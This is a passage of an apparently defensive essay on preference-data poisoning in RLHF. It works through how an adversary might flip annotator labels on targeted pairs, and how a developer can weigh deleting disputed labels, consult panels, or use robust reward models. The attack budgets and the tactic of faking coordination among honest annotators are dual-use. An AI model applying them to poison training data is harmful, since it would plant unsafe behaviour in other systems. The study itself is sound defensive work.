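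This works because random flips aren't aimed at either option. If 20% of labels on a pair with a 73% majority are flipped at random, the majority option, A, still wins 64% of the time. But an adversary who may flip 20% of all labels can choose which ones. Flipping a little over 23% of a pair's labels brings a 73% majority to just under half, so the adversary could do this to about 85% of such pairs.

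An average over the whole dataset can also hide a concentrated attack. Suppose an adversary turns a 73% majority into a 27% minority on 10 of 1,000 equally common pairs. The divergence in Hong and colleagues' formula is 0.46 on each of those pairs but only 0.005 on average. Their theorem would still hold for the average error, but it would be of little use for judging the error on the ten pairs the adversary targeted.

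Hong and colleagues' main reason for optimism also fails here. They think the worst case is unlikely because someone would have to design it around the dataset, and an adversary with access to the file can do that. Preference labels offer some protection that steering angles don't. Because each label has only two possible values, an adversary can't create a narrow spike and has to flip enough labels to change a pair's rate.

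Some defences limit the damage from deliberate attacks. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses TrimmedMLE, a method whose error in the rewards grows roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted data, however an adversary chooses the corruption. But this guarantee assumes that the choice model correctly describes the uncorrupted labels.

If the choice model is wrong, honest annotators' labels use up part of the corruption budget. Explaining the misfitting dataset already requires assuming that 8.6% of its labels were flipped. If honest annotators produced that misfit and the developer also wants protection against an adversary who can corrupt 5% of the labels, the method has to allow for up to 13.6%. Yang and colleagues add that most earlier defences for fixed datasets were built for random noise or for changes in the data after training.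 A good result against either is weak evidence that a method will withstand a deliberate attack.

### A decision rule

The developer should delete disputed labels when the expected cost of keeping them is higher than the expected cost of deleting them. If p is the probability of corruption, this means deleting them when

p > H / (H + C)

where H is the cost of deleting honest labels and C is the cost of keeping corrupted ones. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. If keeping corrupted labels would be 19 times as costly, perhaps because they teach a system to give dangerous instructions, the threshold is 5%. If deleting honest labels would be three times as costly, as it might be for the low-income students, the threshold is 75%.

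The developer can also pay for more evidence first. Suppose H is 30 and C is 60, so the threshold is 33%. A trusted panel of 27 people costs 1 and has a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong explanation, whichever one is true. The table shows the expected cost of each action:

| Probability of corruption | Keep the labels | Delete the labels | Ask the panel and follow its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.6** | 29.7 | 2.5 |
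| 5% | 3.0 | 28.5 | **2.6** |
| 38% | 22.8 | 18.6 | **3.1** |
| 90% | 54.0 | **3.0** | 3.9 |

When the probability of corruption is 38%, asking the panel saves 15.5 compared with deleting the labels immediately. At 1%, asking isn't worthwhile, because even a panel result pointing to corruption would raise the probability only to 16%, still below the threshold.

It is harder to estimate how harmful each mistake would be than to estimate the probability. The harm depends on what the system would do differently, how many people that would affect, how badly, and whether the developer could reverse it. The number of labels is a poor guide, since 0.3% of them were enough for Wu and colleagues' attack on a safety dataset. It makes sense to try several plausible values of H and C, because a precise estimate isn't necessary if the best action stays the same.

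The developer can sometimes compromise between keeping and deleting the labels. At a 38% chance of corruption, the probability-weighted average of the two possible A–C rates is 72%. If the loss grows with the square of the error, using 72% lowers the expected loss by 38% compared with using the recorded rate, and by 62% compared with using 88%. A compromise makes less sense for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse a request.

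If the developer deletes the labels of any group that seems coordinated, an adversary who knows this rule can make an honest minority look coordinated, for example by opening accounts that copy the minority's answers. The developer should delete the accounts linked by outside evidence and keep other people's labels, even those that match the deleted accounts' labels.

### Actions that are safe under both explanations

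The safest action is often to use an answer that does well whether or not the labels are corrupt. The developer can train one reward model with the disputed labels and another without them, then favour outputs that both rate highly. In the misfitting dataset, both models would rate A highest. If all the labels are honest, A beats B 73% of the time and C 62%. If someone flipped A–C labels, A beats C 88% of the time.

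Ahmed and colleagues automate a version of this by training a system to do as well as possible under the worst choice rates within a fixed distance of the recorded ones. In their tests, this system usually did better than a standard one when the choice rates changed. But the rates it plans for can include implausible ones. If the recorded A–C rate is 62%, a distance large enough to include 88% also includes rates as low as 34%, where most people prefer C. A developer with two specific explanations in mind can get a better result by planning for those two.

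Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another cautious method. Their reward model gives each output a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, with a wider range where labels conflict, and they judge the output by the low end of that range. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher from 25% to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. The method can be used without knowing why the labels conflict, but an adversary could lower a good answer's score by creating disagreement about it.

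Limiting each person's influence also helps, for instance by counting 20 accounts with one owner as a single annotator. However, complete protection against dishonest annotators sacrifices too much benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method never gives any of k annotators a reason to lie, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Without further assumptions, such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options.

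Their median rule gives up some of that protection for a better result. Suppose four annotators value a feature at 1 and a fifth values it at −1. If the fifth reports −100 instead, the average drops from 0.6 to −19.2 but the median stays at 1. The same would happen if −100 were the fifth annotator's honest value, so this rule could also ignore the low-income students.

When the dispute is about taste, the system can let users decide. If the A–C labels might reflect a dislike of long answers, a setting for answer length helps people who really dislike them and does little harm if someone invented the preference. Letting users decide wouldn't be suitable for a dispute about safety.

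New labels are useful under either explanation, especially where reward models disagree. Formenti and colleagues trained several preference models and compared their predictions with an AI judge's verdicts. The models' combined prediction disagreed with the judge on 24% of all comparisons, but on 47.5% of the tenth where the models were least certain. Several models trained on the same false labels may agree on the wrong answer, so the developer should also check some randomly chosen pairs.

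For some of the new labels, the developer can ask people to rank three or more answers. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a developer who otherwise has only pairwise choices needs such rankings to identify different types of annotator. Some questions should still show only two answers, in case a third changes how people compare the others.

Sometimes the two explanations call for opposite behaviour on a subject, and no output is acceptable under both. The developer can then leave the subject out of the training data, check that the trained model still handles it as the starting model did, and add its labels later if new evidence supports them.
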